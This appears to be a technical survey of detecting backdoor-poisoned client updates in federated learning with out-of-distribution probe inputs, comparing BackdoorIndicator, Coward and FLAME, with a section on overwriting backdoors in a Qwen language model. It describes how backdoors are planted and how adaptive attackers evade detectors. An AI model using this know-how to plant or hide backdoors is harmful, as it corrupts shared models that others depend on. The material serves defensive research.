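# Detecting poisoned model updates with out-of-distribution probe inputs, and setting the detection threshold

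## Poisoned updates, out-of-distribution inputs and what a server can see

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, such as hospital scans or phone messages, without collecting the data in one place. A central server sends the current model to the participants (clients), each client trains it on private data, and the server averages the models they return. The server cannot check how any client trained, so a malicious client can hide a backdoor in the shared model, which is behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular signal. One family of defences runs each returned model on inputs unrelated to its task, such as handwritten letters for a model that sorts photographs, and checks the outputs for signs of tampering. The defender must then decide how unusual the outputs can be before rejecting a model, usually without knowing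 what the attacker wanted.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. Take a federation that trains an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a public collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, car and bird. The server picks ten clients for the round, one of them malicious, and sends all ten the current global model, a long list of numbers (weights) written G. Client k trains G on its own photographs for a few passes and ends with a slightly different model, w_k. The difference u_k = w_k − G is the client's update. The server then computes

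G_new = G + Σ (n_k / n) · u_k,

where n_k is the number of training examples that client k holds and n is the total over the ten. If all hold equally many, each update counts for one tenth.

When McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights, the resulting model performed badly. When the two had started from the same weights and trained on different data, the averaged model performed better than either of them. Federated averaging relies on this, since every client in a round starts from the same G.

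Client datasets also differ in make-up, because one person photographs birds and another trucks. Such data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed). Simulations imitate the imbalance by dividing each class among the clients in random shares from a Dirichlet distribution, where a lower value of the parameter alpha makes the shares more uneven. The shares are moderately uneven at alpha 0.9, while at 0.2 a few clients may hold most of the trucks.

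The malicious client follows the same protocol, except that it adds a mark, such as a small pattern of pixels in a corner, to some of its photographs and relabels them all "bird". It then trains on these together with its ordinary photographs. The mark is the trigger and "bird" is the target class. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) observed that averaging with the other clients' updates cancels most of a lone backdoored contribution, and that the rest soon fades from the global model. An attacker can respond by submitting poisoned updates over many rounds, or one greatly enlarged update near the end of training. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats repeated poisoning as the more realistic option because it needs no privileged access to the system.

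### Backdoors and the measures of success

A backdoored model must give the attacker's chosen wrong answer on every input in the trigger set and agree with the clean model on every other input, as *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) sets out formally. Bagdasaryan and colleagues distinguished pixel-pattern backdoors, which require someone to edit the image, from semantic backdoors, whose trigger is a feature already present in unedited photographs. In one of their experiments, the model learned to classify green cars as birds.

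The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that receive the target class. It can differ widely between the model that the attacker trained (local ASR) and the merged model after averaging (global ASR). *Coward* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a detection method of the same name, reports both for CIFAR-10. With no defence, local ASR was 95.6% and global ASR was 91.2%. With the Coward detector running, local ASR was 98.9%, but global ASR was only 10.1%. On a ten-class task, a global ASR near 10% means the attack failed, because about a tenth of the test images belong to the target class anyway.

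The detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned updates that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean updates that it flags. If one attacker and nine ordinary clients take part in each of 250 rounds, there are 250 poisoned updates and 2,250 clean ones, so an FPR of 44% means discarding about 990 clean updates.

### What the server knows

In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai (2024) assumed that the attacker has full control of the client's side, including the data, the training procedure, the returned weights and the round in which poisoning begins. The server can read all the weights of every returned model. It has no client data, no information about how the data are divided among the clients, and no other data from the same distribution. Li and colleagues made nearly the same assumptions and also stated that the server may alter the global model as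 it likes before sending it out, which matters for much of what follows.

Under these conditions the server cannot measure ASR, because it would need triggered photographs. It has no photographs of the right kind and does not know what to add to them. It does not know the target class either, but with ten classes it could try each in turn. It could not try every trigger, since a pixel pattern can take any shape, colour and position, and a semantic trigger can be any feature of the world the attacker chooses. Ordinary accuracy does not reveal a competent backdoor, which leaves it unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues point out that validating uploaded models can defeat attackers who only want to spoil the global model, but that backdoors are harder to deal with because they preserve accuracy.

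The assumption that the server can read each returned model is a substantial one. Some federations use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result. Bagdasaryan and colleagues noted that the server then cannot tell whether a malicious model was among the contributions, or who sent it. A defence that probes individual models needs either a federation without that protocol or further cryptography that lets the server check models it cannot read. Nguyen and colleagues designed such cryptography for FLAME.

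### Why comparing the updates is not enough

A server that cannot test for the backdoor can still compare the ten returned models with one another and reject the outliers. FLAME measures the angle between every pair of models and clusters them so that one group contains more than half, or at least six of the ten. It discards the models outside that group. It then shrinks any remaining update longer than the median and adds random noise to the merged model to weaken any backdoor the filter missed.

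Li and Dai tested FLAME on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and alpha set to 0.2. Ordinary clients trained at a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.05. Li and Dai varied only the learning rate of the single attacker, which planted a pixel-pattern backdoor over 250 rounds. The last column comes from matching runs with no defence.

| Attacker's learning rate | TPR | FPR | Global ASR with FLAME | Global ASR, no defence |
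|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 44.2% | 83.0% | 66.8% |
| 0.025 | 1.6% | 44.0% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| 0.04 | 38.8% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 79.3% |
| 0.055 | 100.0% | 33.6% | 13.0% | 88.1% |

FLAME always catches an attacker who trains at about the same rate as everyone else, and never catches one who trains at a fifth of that rate. The false positive rates hardly depend on the attack, and simple arithmetic nearly reproduces them. Suppose that FLAME keeps six of the ten models in every round, the smallest majority allowed. It then drops four of the nine clean updates (44%) if it keeps the attacker's, and three of the nine (33%) if it drops the attacker's. Weighting these two cases by the TPR in the third row gives 40.1%, the same figure as in the table.

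The same arithmetic explains why FLAME made three of the four attacks stronger. When it drops four clean updates and keeps the poisoned one, the attacker's weight in the average rises from one tenth to one sixth. Without a defence, the slowest rate yields an ASR of 66.8%, compared with 88.1% for the fastest, but FLAME's mistaken rejections made up most of that difference.

FLAME fails here because a poisoned model trained in small steps stays close to G, the starting point for all ten models. With very unequal data, the clean models move away from G in different directions, so the poisoned model sits in the middle, closer to many clean models than they are to one another. Li and colleagues saw the same thing in their CIFAR-10 simulation at alpha 0.3, where the malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than most and unremarkable in direction. Multi-Krum, an older method that keeps the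 updates nearest to their neighbours, has the same weakness even though it uses straight-line distance instead of angles. Its TPR went from 0% to 100% over the same four learning rates.

Two studies found opposite effects of unequal client data on FLAME. At the learning rate of 0.055, Li and Dai found that FLAME's TPR fell from 100% to 54.4% as the data became more even, from alpha 0.2 to 0.9. Li and colleagues, with an attacker who trained at the same rate as the other clients, found the reverse on the same dataset, with a TPR of 99% at alpha 0.9 and 62% at 0.3. The simulations differ in learning rates and other settings, and neither paper explains the discrepancy. Either result is bad for a defender, because the server does not know how unequal its clients' data are.

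Nguyen and colleagues did not expect FLAME's filter to catch every poisoned model. They wrote that an attacker can make a poisoned model arbitrarily hard to distinguish, and they relied on the shrinking and the noise to handle the rest. In one of their tests, on network traffic from household devices, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and varied their share of poisoned data to blend in. None of the models that the filter flagged was poisoned, and global ASR was 100% with the filter alone. With all three steps it was 0%, but the 83% in the table shows that the later steps do not always make up for what the filter misses. Because the attacker chooses how far the poisoned model strays from the others, a detector does better to look for something that the attacker cannot remove without losing the backdoor.

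### Inputs from outside the training data

A server may be able to detect a poisoned update from the model's behaviour on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the data the model was trained to handle. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these might be handwritten characters from EMNIST, photographs from the hundred other categories of CIFAR-100, or random noise. The OOD inputs that the server runs through a model are called its probe set. The server can always obtain one, because it can use a public dataset or generate random noise. Li and Dai require only that the true classes of the probe images not overlap with those of the task.

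Li and Dai argue that handwritten letters are relevant to a trigger the server has never seen because a triggered image is also out of distribution. A car with a strange patch in the corner, labelled "bird", looks nothing like the real birds from which the model learned that class. To install the backdoor, the attacker has to train the model to assign some unfamiliar inputs to the target class, which ordinary clients don't do. If this also changes how the model treats other unfamiliar inputs, the change will show up on the probe set. Whether that happens is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the trigger and the probe set.

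The main complication is that clean networks also classify OOD inputs unevenly, often assigning them with confidence to one or a few classes. This is called OOD prediction bias. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) may partly explain it. The paper reports that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions drift towards a constant, often close to the best prediction possible without using the input. For a classifier with the usual loss, that prediction is the class frequencies in the training data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes the drift to networks with many input dimensions, whose normalisation layers and bounded outputs keep predictions from becoming extreme. A client with mostly trucks could therefore return a clean model that classifies nearly every probe image as a truck. This can happen even when the model's confidence is low, because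 a slight but constant lean towards one class is enough to make it the top prediction every time. A detector that looks for many probe inputs assigned to one class will therefore raise false alarms, and Li and colleagues traced many of BackdoorIndicator's false alarms to this bias.

### Batch normalisation and its running statistics

A technical detail can also spoil a probe. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. During training such a layer takes each internal signal x, subtracts the signal's mean μ over the current batch of images, and divides by its standard deviation:

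x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where σ² is the variance over the batch and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer then rescales and shifts the result by two learned weights. In use, a model's answer to one image should not depend on which other images happen to be in the batch, so the layer switches to fixed values of μ and σ². Implementations usually take these from running averages kept during training. *Revisit Batch Normalization* (2018) gives the rule for the mean as

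μ_running ← (1 − a) · μ_running + a · μ_batch,

with a corresponding rule for the variance. The constant a sets how fast the old value fades. At a = 0.1, less than a tenth of it remains after 22 batches.

Suppose the server trains the global model on handwritten letters and a client then trains it on photographs. The client's batches quickly overwrite the running statistics. If the server then tests the returned model on letters, every normalisation layer will normalise them as though they were photographs, and the model may do badly even if its weights still encode what it learned from the letters. The server can fix this by saving the statistics from its own training and restoring them before the test, which changes none of the learned weights.

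Li and Dai make the opposite swap before sending the model out, so that clients receive statistics that suit photographs. With EMNIST as the probe set, accuracy on the main task was 87.0% with this swap and 72.7% without it. With CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's, the swap made almost no difference (84.8% against 84.3%). Li and colleagues also use both swaps.

### Three designs

In BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the global model before each round to give arbitrary labels to a set of OOD images. Ordinary training should erase this association, whereas a backdoor with the same target class should help preserve it, so the server rejects models that still give too many of the images their assigned labels.

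In Coward, the server trains the model to give a fixed answer to OOD images that carry the server's own trigger. A backdoor with a different target class should overwrite that association, so a low score is suspicious. A clean model that strongly favors one answer is less likely to be flagged by mistake.

A server can also examine returned models' outputs without first planting a signal in the global model. Among other measurements, DeepSight, an earlier defence, compares each returned model's prediction scores with those of the global model. This approach leaves the global model unchanged and saves the server a round of extra training, but the server then has to separate the effect of a backdoor from any skew that the client's own data produced, without a planted signal to help.

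## Controlled experiments: what a second backdoor does to the first

BackdoorIndicator works only if an attacker's training preserves an association that the server planted earlier, while Coward works only if that training destroys one. Each design came from an experiment on a single network, with no clients or averaging. The researchers planted one backdoor, then another, and tracked the first one's ASR. Both experiments used a ResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The two backdoors had the same target class in BackdoorIndicator's experiment and different target classes in Coward's.

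### Same target: the coexistence effect

Li and Dai trained a ResNet-18 on a mix of ordinary and poisoned photographs. Their first backdoor was semantic, triggered by a car in front of a wall with vertical stripes. At a chosen training step, they replaced the striped-wall images with images that had a pixel pattern and were labelled with the same target class. In a control run, they removed the striped-wall images at the same step and continued training on ordinary photographs alone.

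The striped-wall backdoor persisted in the network that went on to learn the pixel backdoor, and it faded quickly in the control. This is the coexistence effect, which Li and Dai call a maintaining effect. They saw a clear difference between the runs only after restoring, for the test, the batch-normalisation statistics they had saved just before the switch. Until then, the striped-wall backdoor's ASR had fallen in both runs. Li and Dai traced this to the batch-normalisation layers, whose running statistics follow the most recent batches.

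The control run was needed because restoring old statistics might revive an old backdoor by itself. Li and Dai restored them in both runs and the backdoor still faded in the control, so the restoration alone does not explain the result. The surviving association was in the weights, but the striped-wall trigger stopped working in both runs when the network used its current statistics, as it would for any ordinary user. The association is therefore of little use to an attacker, but a server can exploit it by restoring saved statistics whenever it tests a model.

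The experiment covers one pair of triggers, and according to a footnote in the paper, the observation may not hold for arbitrary combinations of backdoors. Ordinary forgetting can also outweigh the preserving effect. In Li and Dai's later federated simulations, a planted association faded faster when the attacker trained at a higher learning rate, and a backdoor preserved it less well when the task had more classes.

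### Different targets: the collision effect

Li and colleagues, who designed Coward, ran a similar sequence with two target classes. Their first backdoor used WaNet, a trigger that warps the whole image too slightly for people to notice, and sent warped images to class 1. The second used a pixel pattern and class 0. They also switched the batch-normalisation statistics for the test. As the network learned the pixel backdoor, the ASR of the warping backdoor fell steadily. It fell clearly less in a comparison run with ordinary fine-tuning, where some loss still occurred because networks forget what they are no longer trained on. Li and colleagues call the extra loss a collision effect.

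They then repeated the comparison using the kind of mark that Coward plants, a trigger on handwritten digits aimed at class 8. Backdoor training and ordinary fine-tuning again had clearly different effects, but only when the batch normalisation statistics were switched. Batch normalisation thus hid the collision effect just as it had hidden coexistence, because under the wrong statistics an earlier association seems to vanish whatever the network learns next.

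Ordinary fine-tuning is a rather weak control. A network that already classifies CIFAR-10 well has little left to learn from more CIFAR-10 photographs, so its weights change slowly. A new backdoor is a new task, so the initial errors are large and cause large weight changes, which could damage older associations regardless of the labels involved. A stronger control would be to plant the same pixel pattern with class 1 as its target and test whether the warping backdoor survives. Li and Dai's experiment comes close to this, but with a different first trigger. Neither paper reports a run that changes only the target class, so the contrast between preserving and erasing the first backdoor relies on comparing results across two papers.

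Coward's federated simulations give indirect evidence that the collision effect extends to more triggers. Li and colleagues paired each of six server triggers with each of three attacker triggers. In all 18 pairings, at least 96.5% of poisoned updates had lost enough of the server's mark for the detector to flag them. In another test, they kept the attacker's target at class 0 and aimed the mark at each of classes 1 to 9 in turn, and the TPR was at least 98.5% every time. They did not aim the mark at class 0, which would have been the most informative of the ten cases because it is the only one in which coexistence predicts that the mark should survive.

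### The shared-region explanation

Li and Dai attribute coexistence to triggered images being out of distribution. Later training on ordinary images gradually erases the link between triggered images and the target class, but they argue that a second backdoor with the same target preserves this link because its images are also out of distribution. Li and colleagues extended the argument to collisions. In their account, triggers typically fall in a shared region of the network's feature space (the space of internal signals that it computes from an image), outside the clean data. A later backdoor with the same target reinforces that region's label, and one with a different target replaces the label.

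A simplified calculation shows what this requires. Suppose that only the last layer of the network changes. For an image with features h, a list of numbers, this layer gives class c the score w_c · h, where w_c is the list of weights for that class. Let h_A be the features of an image with the earlier trigger and h_B those of an image with the later one. One training step on the later image, with label y and learning rate η, changes the earlier image's score for class c by

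Δ_c = η · (1[c = y] − p_c) · (h_A · h_B).

Here 1[c = y] equals 1 for class y and 0 for all others, and p_c is the probability that the network currently assigns to class c on the later image. If the two sets of features overlap, h_A · h_B is positive, and the step raises the earlier image's score for y and lowers its score for every other class. This strengthens the earlier backdoor if y is also its target. Otherwise, the earlier backdoor gets weaker and its images begin to shift towards y. If the features do not overlap, the step has no effect on the earlier image.

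One mechanism can therefore produce both effects, but only to the extent that the two triggers produce similar features. Two images can both be far from the clean training photographs without being close to each other. The formula also covers ordinary forgetting, because clean photographs share some features with triggered ones, so training on them moves the predictions for triggered images back towards ordinary labels. For a second backdoor to matter, its images must resemble the earlier trigger's images more than clean photographs do, or at least shift those predictions more strongly. Real training also changes the earlier layers, which changes how much the features overlap, so the calculation is only a guide. Li and Dai leave a proper theoretical account to future research.

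If the pixel backdoor overwrote the warping backdoor, as the explanation implies, warped images should have moved to class 0. If the network merely forgot the warping backdoor, they should have returned to their true classes. ASR falls in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own. An illustration from Coward's federated simulations supports overwriting. In one poisoned model, handwritten digits moved into the attacker's class whether or not they carried the server's trigger.

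More direct evidence for a shared region comes from a federated run in which the server planted no backdoor. Li and colleagues ran EMNIST images through the models of five clients from one round, including an attacker with target class 0. The attacker's model assigned a large share of the images to class 0, although they carried no trigger. The backdoor had evidently spread to images that shared little with its trigger except being unfamiliar. However, some of the clean models also put nearly all the images from certain groups into a single class, which is the OOD prediction bias that any network can show. Because the illustration includes only one attacker, it is hard to say how much of the bias towards class 0 came from the backdoor.

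### Experiments with ten triggers

The closest thing to an independent test is *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024). Li, He and colleagues planted ten kinds of trigger in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, one after another, with ten passes through the data for each. A single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 91.9% at first, which dropped to 41.0% after they planted a checkerboard pattern and to 2.5% after the next trigger. Almost all the triggers declined in this way, but some also recovered. The checkerboard's ASR had fallen to 45%, then returned to 100% after they planted Dynamic, a trigger that an algorithm generates separately for each image. They suspect that the two patterns have similar pixel distributions.

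These results are hard to assign to either effect, because the paper does not state whether the triggers in the sequence shared a target and does not mention restoring batch-normalisation statistics. The checkerboard's recovery suggests that they did share a target, because if Dynamic had pointed to another class, training on it should have sent checkerboard images to that class instead of back to their old target. But in that case most of the later backdoors failed to preserve earlier ones with the same target, which is the opposite of what Li and Dai found. Outdated statistics may explain some of the loss, as they did in Li and Dai's uncorrected curves, and the footnote about arbitrary combinations may explain the rest.

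The result was different when Li, He and colleagues planted all ten triggers at once, each in 1% of the training images. Averaged over four network designs, ASR was 98.5% when the triggers had a common target and 86.4% when they did not. In both cases, plots of the network's features showed separate clusters for different triggers. A network can evidently keep several triggers apart and give them different labels, so the strictest version of the explanation, in which one region holds one label, cannot be right. Erasure seems to depend on whether the network learns the triggers together or in sequence. Joint training includes examples of each trigger, which keep its label in place, whereas in sequential training the later data contains no examples of the earlier trigger. Planted probes rely on the sequential case, since clients never see the images that the server used.

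Most of the ASR lost without a common target came from two triggers, the checkerboard (51.6%) and the same pattern with adversarial noise (41.8%). With a common target, both had worked almost every time. This fits the calculation above well, since the two triggers that look most alike interfere with each other when their labels differ, and the change barely affects the other eight. It also suggests that the visual similarity of two triggers can matter as much as their target classes.

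Two other results suggest that backdoors can interfere even when a network learns them together. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021) reports that each attacker's success drops when several attackers poison the same model at equal rates. Li, He and colleagues saw no such drop on their ResNet-18, where ten triggers with a common target averaged 98.0% both together and alone. The second result comes from a Coward test in which the attacker planted an imitation of the server's mark alongside the real backdoor, guessing at the mark's class. The attacker's local ASR fell from 98.9% to 90.4% when the guess changed every five rounds, and to 73.9% when it changed every round. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a collision between the two backdoors. The constant relabelling may have contributed just as much, since ASR fell much further when the guess changed more often.

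Li, He and colleagues offer three tentative mechanisms. Conspicuous triggers may dominate training and suppress subtle ones. Triggers with overlapping features may activate the same neurons. Traces of a suppressed trigger may also remain in the weights, where a similar pattern could reactivate them. The second mechanism is essentially the shared-region idea, but limited to triggers that resemble each other. The team describes the theory of such interactions as underexplored and plans to study it using information theory and spectral analysis.

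### Overwriting in a language model

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Collapse*, looked for the same phenomenon inside a language model. They started with a version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in which the phrase "Current year: 2024" made answers begin with "Aha". They then planted two new trigger phrases that made the model reply "What can I say". In plots of the final layer's signals, prompts with the old trigger lay close to prompts with the new ones and well away from clean prompts. They found no such simple pattern in the middle layers.

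Lin and colleagues attribute this clustering to overwritten answers, although it looks like a shared region. The new training changes the model's response to the old trigger, and prompts that lead to similar responses produce similar signals just before the output. If so, the clustering results from the collision and cannot also cause it. Li and colleagues propose that the region existed beforehand, in which case it would have to appear before the new backdoors are added, and probably in earlier layers too. The overwriting was incomplete. To strengthen it, Lin and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pulls the representations of their own triggers together.

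In their other experiment, Lin and colleagues disabled single attention heads, the components that move information between words, in the layers that mattered most to each backdoor. Before the new backdoors were added, disabling one head reduced the old trigger's ASR by 40% on average. Afterwards the reduction was 94%, and the old backdoor's critical layer had moved from layer 18 to layer 4, the layer the new backdoors depended on. Lin and colleagues conclude that the old backdoor had come to use the same pathway as the new ones. This supports the idea that a later backdoor can take over an earlier one even when their triggers are unrelated. However, the old and new backdoors had different target outputs, so the experiment did not test whether a later backdoor with the same target would preserve an earlier one.

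## Federated simulations: a planted task that poisoned updates retain

Li and Dai built BackdoorIndicator on the coexistence effect. The server plants the earlier association by training the model to give OOD images arbitrary labels, then checks which returned models have kept it.

### One round with a planted task

The server first assembles a probe set of OOD images, 800 by default. Li and Dai took them from CIFAR-100 when the federation's task was CIFAR-10, and from CIFAR-10 when the task was CIFAR-100 or EMNIST. The server gives each image x_i a label y_i drawn at random from the classes of the main task:

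D = {(x_i, y_i)}, i = 1, …, 800, with y_i uniform over the classes.

A photograph of a chair might therefore be labeled "frog". With random labels, the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's target class, because with ten classes about 80 images carry the target label whichever class it is.

At the start of a round, the server saves the batch-normalisation statistics of the global model G and trains the model on the probe set. It minimises

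L(w) = L_task(w; D) + λ · ‖w − G‖²,

where L_task is the usual classification loss and the second term penalises weights that move far from G. By default λ is 0.1 and training lasts 200 steps. None of these steps includes an image from the main task, so without the penalty the model would lose some of its ordinary accuracy. Call the result P. The server saves the statistics that P acquired on the probe images, puts back the ones it saved from G, and sends P to the ten clients.

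Each client trains P on its own data and returns an update u_k, so that the returned model is w_k = P + u_k. The server restores the statistics it saved after planting and runs the probe set through w_k. For each class c it computes a_c, the share of the images labelled c that w_k still classifies as c. The detection score is the highest of these shares:

s(w_k) = max over c of a_c(w_k).

The server rejects the update if the score reaches the threshold, which is 95% for CIFAR-10 and EMNIST and 85% for CIFAR-100, where the planted labels fade faster. It takes the highest-scoring class to be the attacker's target. Finally, it averages the accepted updates, a set A, and adds the average to P:

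G_new = P + (1/|A|) · Σ u_k, summed over the accepted clients.

The new global model builds on P instead of G, so it keeps whatever part of the planted task the clients' training did not erase.

The server needs the maximum because a backdoor aimed at "bird" should preserve accuracy only on the images labelled "bird", which are about a tenth of the probe set, so accuracy over all 800 images might hardly change. But the maximum also makes false alarms more likely. If a clean model classifies every probe image as a truck, because of the OOD prediction bias that Li and colleagues blame for many of the method's false alarms, it gets every image labelled "truck" right and scores 100%, even though it has retained nothing of the planted task and is right on only about 10% of the probe set.

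### Results across 48 attacks

Li and Dai ran their main tests in the CIFAR-10 simulation they had used for FLAME, with 100 clients, ten per round and alpha 0.2. One attacker joined every round for 250 rounds, starting at round 400, 800 or 1,200. They tested four backdoors. Two were the pixel pattern and the striped-wall semantic trigger from their earlier experiment. The others were a blended backdoor, which mixes a faint noise image into the whole photograph, and an edge-case backdoor, which uses examples that are rare in the data.

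They trained each backdoor in four ways. The plain attacker mixes poisoned images into the ordinary ones. Projected gradient descent (PGD) keeps the model within a fixed distance of its previous state. Neurotoxin confines the backdoor to weights that ordinary clients rarely change, so that it lasts longer. Chameleon also aims to make the backdoor last, by adjusting how the network represents poisoned images relative to certain clean ones. Four kinds of backdoor, four training methods and three starting rounds make 48 attacks. The table gives the TPR for each training method and starting round, averaged over the four kinds of backdoor.

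| Training method | Start at round 400 | Start at round 800 | Start at round 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.7% | 84.1% | 85.7% |
| PGD | 75.3% | 73.2% | 80.7% |
| Neurotoxin | 62.6% | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Chameleon | 43.0% | 64.2% | 73.0% |

Among the 48 attacks, a plain pixel-pattern attack that began at round 1,200 gave both the highest TPR (99.2%) and the lowest FPR (15.0%). The median TPR is about 74%, and the TPR reaches 90% for only eight attacks. The lowest TPR is 16.8%, for a semantic backdoor that began at round 400 and used Chameleon. Pixel patterns were the easiest to catch, with an average TPR of 85%, and edge-case backdoors the hardest, at 64%. Many studies of federated backdoors use pixel patterns as their standard attack, so results for that trigger alone overstate how well the method detects backdoors in general.

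The median FPR is about 24%, so the server discards roughly two of the nine clean updates in each round. FLAME's rate in the same simulation is about twice as high. The discards had little effect on main-task accuracy, which ranged from 3.4 percentage points below to 3.0 points above the matching runs without a defence. But overall accuracy would not reveal whether the server kept rejecting the same clients, and a client with very unusual data is the most likely to be rejected repeatedly.

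BackdoorIndicator did best where FLAME was weakest, catching 98.0% of the poisoned updates when the pixel-pattern attacker trained at a learning rate of 0.01, while FLAME caught none. Across four learning rates and three degrees of inequality in the client data, BackdoorIndicator always caught at least 87.2%. These runs are good evidence for testing how a model behaves instead of comparing updates.

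### How much protection a given detection rate buys

Global ASR stayed below 35% in all 48 attacks, although the server often missed a third or more of the poisoned updates. In one attack, which trained a blended backdoor with Neurotoxin from round 400, the server missed 140 poisoned updates (56%), but global ASR was 26.1%, compared with 78.9% without a defence. Li and Dai argue that backdoors are hard to establish early in training because clean updates are then more likely to conflict with them.

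A much higher TPR can give worse protection. In the runs with the most even client data (alpha 0.9), an attacker who trained at a learning rate of 0.055 got only 10.4% of the poisoned updates past the server (26 in 250 rounds), yet global ASR reached 56.2%. At a learning rate of 0.01 with the same data, the server caught every poisoned update and global ASR was 9.6%, about the same as for a clean model. Larger training steps make each accepted update more damaging. They also erase more of the planted task, which helps poisoned updates get past the server. Timing probably matters too, since Li and Dai measured global ASR when the attacker stopped, and a poisoned update accepted shortly before then would have had little time to fade.

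The detector's lowest TPR was 16.8%, against the Chameleon attack. In that case, global ASR was 19.6% with the detector and 20.6% without it. The detector made little difference, but the low TPR is less alarming than it looks because the attack had limited success even without a defence. TPR and global ASR therefore have to be read together, and both have to be compared with an undefended run.

Li and Dai also tested several attackers at once. With 20%, 40% and 60% of each round's clients malicious, their method's TPR was 97.2%, 95.8% and 93.8%. FoolsGold, an older method that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another, caught at least 99.7% of the malicious updates in the same runs, but it also discarded between 30% and 43% of the clean ones. A planted task does not depend on an honest majority, because the server tests each returned model separately. This is an advantage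 over FLAME, whose TPR was zero in all three cases.

### Other tasks and networks

On CIFAR-100, with the threshold at 85%, the server caught 77% to 100% of the poisoned updates across twelve combinations of backdoor and training method, with a false positive rate of 15.8% to 23.9%. Chameleon was no harder to detect than the other methods on this dataset, so its success on CIFAR-10 may depend on details of that task.

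On EMNIST the TPR was at least 92%, but false alarms were much more common. The plain attack gave a TPR of 99.0% and an FPR of 35.4%, so the server discarded about three of every nine clean updates. The FPR also varied with the network. With the same task and kind of attack, it was 15.0% for a ResNet-18, 38.0% for the deeper ResNet-34 and 10.5% for VGG16. The TPR varied much less, from 91.9% to 99.2%. Li and Dai used a 95% threshold for all three networks, but clean models evidently reach it more often with some networks than with others.

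False alarms also became rarer as the clients' data became more even. Averaged over the attackers' learning rates, the FPR fell from 19% at alpha 0.2 to 14% at alpha 0.9 on CIFAR-10, from 20% to 12% on CIFAR-100, and from 40% to 23% on EMNIST. This is consistent with OOD prediction bias in clients with lopsided data causing many of the false alarms.

On CIFAR-10, the FPR for the plain pixel attack fell from 25.7% to 15.0% as the starting round moved from 400 to 1,200. Li and Dai attribute this to clean updates becoming smaller and more alike as training progresses. Their explanation is less convincing here. That change would help a detector that compares updates with one another, but BackdoorIndicator relies on clean training to erase the planted labels, and smaller updates should erase less. A better-trained model may instead be less likely to assign all unfamiliar images to one class, although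 the simulations do not test this.

### Choosing the probe set and planting it

For their tests of individual settings, Li and Dai used plain attackers who started at round 1,200 and continued for 100 rounds. They repeated each run five times. The source of the probe images made little difference to the TPR but a large one to the FPR:

| Probe images | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Varied natural images | 95.8% | 19.0% |
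| CIFAR-100 | 95.6% | 22.4% |
| EMNIST characters | 93.0% | 32.3% |
| Random noise | 90.0% | 41.3% |

The server rejects clean updates more often when the probe images are less similar to CIFAR-10's photographs. Ordinary photographs share more features with natural probe images than with handwriting or noise, so training on photographs should disturb the planted labels more when the probes are natural images. Clean models may also be more likely to assign handwriting and noise to a single class. Either explanation would fit the high FPR on EMNIST, where the task was handwriting and the probe images were photographs. Exchanging the two datasets' roles gave nearly the same FPR (35.4% and 32.3%). A server with no other probe data can use random noise, as Li and Dai point out, but it would discard about four in ten clean updates.

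The number of images matters mainly when it is very small. The FPR was 53.2% with 100 images, 23.5% with 200, and between 19% and 24% with 500 to 1,100. This may be because a small class can get a high score by chance. If the server draws the labels independently, 100 images give each of ten classes about ten images on average, and the smallest class probably has five or six. If a clean model still gives 80% of the images their planted labels, it would get all six images in a class right about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), but it would almost never get 76 out of 80 right. Because the score is the maximum over classes, a perfect result in one small class is enough for a rejection.

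By that reasoning, CIFAR-100 should have been difficult, since 800 images provide only about eight for each of its hundred classes. But its FPR was modest, which Li and Dai explain by saying that models forget a task with more classes faster, so clean models score lower. The probe set therefore does not have to grow in proportion to the number of classes.

Results with two other settings suggest that the defaults plant the task more firmly than necessary. With ten training steps instead of 200, the FPR was 16.0% instead of 22.4%, and the TPR was essentially the same. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3, which keeps P closer to G, lowered the FPR to 14.9% and raised main-task accuracy from 84.8% to 86.0%. With no penalty, main-task accuracy was only 76.1%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between runs, but both changes lowered the FPR. Clean clients erase a lightly planted task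 more easily, and the attacker's training still preserves it.

### An attacker who knows about the defence

Any client receives P and can find out how BackdoorIndicator works, so Li and Dai tested an attacker who adjusted the local training to evade it. The TPR fell to 53.0% and global ASR rose to 39.1%. They then added norm clipping, in which the server shrinks every update longer than a fixed bound. Clipping limits how far an attacker can move a model from P, and so how much of the planted task the attacker can erase. The TPR recovered to 75.3%, and global ASR fell to 9.9%.

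Global ASR recovers more than TPR, probably because clipping also weakens the poisoned updates that the server accepts. The test covers one strategy with three runs, and global ASR without clipping varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 15 points). Li and Dai argue that automated methods for adapting an attack to a defence would fail here because the server keeps the probe set secret and the attacker cannot compute the score. They did not test how well an attacker could do by guessing the probe set, and guessing is easier because they recommend drawing probes from public datasets.

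### Independent tests with stealthier attacks

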